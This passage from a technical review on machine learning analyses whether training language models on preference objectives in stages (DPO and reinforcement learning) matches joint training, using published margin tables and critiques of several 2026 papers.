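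Every stage used $\beta = 0.3$ and took the previous stage's model as its reference. The penalties therefore match across orders, and both orders have the same exact target, with $\lambda = 1$. Each stage made one pass over at most 9,000 pairs. The experiments used one seed and had no jointly trained control.

Bhandari and colleagues evaluated every model on held-out pairs for both objectives. They report the margin, which here is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. They measure it relative to the original model at every stage, so margins from different stages are comparable. They also publish each first-stage model's margin on the objective it wasn't trained on, so their results can be used to test additivity too. In the table, the third column gives the effect of training on the other objective alone, and the fourth is the sum of the second and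 third.

| Objective tested | Trained alone | Other objective alone | Sum | Final, if trained first | Final, if trained second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF harmless | 0.925 | −0.362 | 0.563 | 0.707 | 0.609 |
| HH-RLHF helpful | 0.731 | −0.508 | 0.223 | 0.228 | 0.283 |
| HelpSteer2 verbosity | 4.048 | −0.363 | 3.685 | 3.776 | 3.780 |
| HelpSteer2 coherence | 0.925 | −0.005 | 0.920 | 0.720 | 1.023 |
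| PKU-SafeRLHF harmless | 14.071 | 1.318 | 15.389 | 16.930 | 13.184 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF helpful | 0.622 | 0.761 | 1.383 | 1.230 | 1.575 |
| UltraFeedback instructions | 8.195 | 6.152 | 14.347 | 15.114 | 15.745 |
| UltraFeedback honesty | 5.331 | 7.471 | 12.802 | 13.114 | 13.572 |

The last two columns would be equal if the order of training did not matter. They are nearly equal for verbosity and differ by about 4% for UltraFeedback. The gap is wider for HH-RLHF, at 0.707 against 0.609 for harmlessness and 0.228 against 0.283 for helpfulness. It is about a quarter for both PKU-SafeRLHF objectives, and widest for coherence, which ended at 1.023 when trained second but 0.720 when trained first. Most objectives ended somewhat higher when trained second, but harmlessness ended higher when trained first in both datasets. Without repeated seeds, it is impossible to tell which of these gaps exceed the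 normal variation between runs.

Accuracy, the share of pairs on which the margin is positive, depended less on order, differing by at most four percentage points for each of the eight objectives. Even the coherence models differed by 2.8 points, at 59.8% and 57.0%.

When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on HH-RLHF, the helpfulness margin fell from 0.731 to 0.228. Bhandari and colleagues report this as a loss of 68.8%, the largest in the paper. But adding the effects of the two objectives would have produced nearly the same fall, without any forgetting. Harmlessness training lowers the helpfulness margin by 0.508 on its own, and it lowered it by 0.503 as the second stage. If the second stage had overwritten the first, the final margin would have been near −0.508.

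All sixteen final margins lie within 27% of the corresponding sum, and most lie within about 12%. In UltraFeedback, honesty training raised the margin for instruction following by a similar amount on its own (6.152) and as a second stage (6.919). The clearest exception is again coherence, which verbosity training hardly affected on its own but lowered by 0.205 as a second stage. This looks like real interference of the kind the exact theory rules out, though the dataset was small and the run lasted only about 69 steps.

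These results support the claim that DPO steps with a chained reference add up, but they don't show that the sum is correct. If a network's log-probabilities changed linearly with its parameters, the DPO loss in the second stage would depend only on the change in parameters since that stage began, so the same batches would produce the same change from any starting model. Margins would then add up, and both training orders would give the same result, even if every run stopped long before its minimum or generalized badly to other responses. A short run with small adapters may be close to this case. Only a joint control trained to convergence, or scores known in advance, could show that chained training produces $\pi_{r+\lambda g}$.

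Average margins can also be misleading. In PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness training raised the average helpfulness margin from 0.622 to 1.230, but accuracy on the same pairs fell from 67.3% to 57.4%. The margin must have grown a lot on some pairs and shrunk on many others.

Bhandari and colleagues tracked the per-token margins of individual preference pairs. After harmlessness training on HH-RLHF, only 39.3% of helpfulness pairs had a higher margin than before, and margins fell most in the quarter of pairs where they were initially highest. In UltraFeedback, the pairs with the highest initial margins had the largest increases. These uneven changes are compatible with joint and two-step training being equal, because an exact second step changes each pair's margin by the difference between its two answers' scores on the new objective. If the most clearly helpful answers also tend to be less cautious,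 the margins of their pairs should fall most in a harmlessness step.

Bhandari and colleagues also tested whether the two objectives push the parameters in opposite directions. During the second stage, the gradients of the current and previous objectives were almost perpendicular in all eight runs, with cosines between −0.007 and 0.028. They conclude that directly opposing gradients are probably not the main cause of the changes, and suggest drift or differences in the strength of the training signal instead.

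The cosine between the two gradients seems too insensitive a measure to support much of a conclusion. UltraFeedback's instruction-following stage raised the honesty margin by 7.783, yet the cosine during that stage was −0.001. If the cosine stays near zero when one objective helps the other this much, it could also stay near zero when one harms the other. Gradients from small batches are noisy, which pushes their cosines towards zero.

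A second diagnostic has a similar weakness. The adapters' movement in the second stage was perpendicular to their position after the first. But that position vector had almost the same length in all eight runs, between 48.8 and 49.4, so it probably consists mostly of the adapters' random initial values, and almost any update would be perpendicular to those.

### Staged and joint reinforcement learning

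Reinforcement learning experiments more often include joint training as a comparison. In *STAGE*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 15 preferences, such as accuracy, candor and creativity, using scores from a large language model. Their method adds the preferences one at a time and keeps all earlier ones in the reward. They compared it with training on all 15 at once and with an adaptation of SPO that trains in 15 separate stages. The table shows average scores over 16 benchmark results.

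| Method | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.8 | 52.4 |
| Adapted SPO, easy to hard | 6.6 | 23.1 |
| Adapted SPO, hard to easy | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| All at once, one overall score | 39.3 | 57.6 |
| All at once, equal weights | 39.2 | 56.7 |
| STAGE | 44.8 | 62.9 |

The sequential runs ended far below the untrained models, and Tong and colleagues take this as support for keeping earlier objectives active. However, their adaptation split the training data into 15 parts by source and used each part as a stand-in for one preference, rather than training on one preference per stage. A stage could thus consist of mathematics problems or counselling conversations, and nothing in the sequence corresponds to a sum of 15 scores.

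The size of the collapse also suggests that the training was broken. The small model's score on detecting computer-generated reviews fell from 52% to 5%. The task has only two labels, so a model that had merely forgotten it would still guess right half the time. This model had probably stopped giving usable answers. The result is therefore poor evidence against sequential training in general, and even poorer evidence about the equality.

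Most of STAGE's average advantage over joint training comes from two results on OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusal. Without them, STAGE averages 40.3 for the small model and 60.6 for the larger one, compared with 40.7 and 59.4 for joint training on one overall score. If the reference model were fixed, the order in which earlier preferences were added would not affect the target of STAGE's last stage, so any benefit of staging would have to come from how training reaches that target. Isolating that benefit requires a run with the same adaptive weights and all 15 preferences from the start, which Tong and colleagues leave to future work. They also relied on single runs and automatic judges.

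Studies of reasoning and agent tasks disagree about whether training in stages does harm. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents in five environments one after another. They performed about as well as agents trained on a random mixture of all five, and largely kept their earlier skills. *Falcon-H1R* (2026) got its best average on mathematics and programming benchmarks by training on mathematics first and programming second, though the gain was modest. Mixing the two in each batch did not outperform the alternatives. The developers then used mathematics alone for the final model. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes single-domain stages as remarkably resistant to forgetting, but its developers added a step in which the model learns from the best intermediate model for each domain, to recover benchmark scores that had fallen during training.

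Two other papers found more damage. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) trained models on general chat and mathematics in sequence, and training on the second domain typically lowered performance on the first. The first stage could also limit how much the model gained from the second, which comparing scores only before and after the second stage would not show.

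*Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) is closer to a test of order. It trained on three families of puzzles one after another, for 240 steps each, in two orders, and compared the results with joint training on all nine tasks. The sequential runs had lower accuracy on their worst task than the joint method, and accuracy on earlier puzzles fell once training moved on. The two orders also gave noticeably different results. Each family got the same number of steps in both orders, so unequal training cannot explain the difference.

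Forgetting between such tasks differs from a trade-off between reward and safety because puzzles from different families have different prompts, and the right answer to one doesn't constrain the answer to another. The combined optimum is therefore also optimal for each family, so the model doesn't have to get worse at the earlier puzzles. But the equality between joint and two-step training guarantees this only if the second step also penalizes drift on the earlier prompts.
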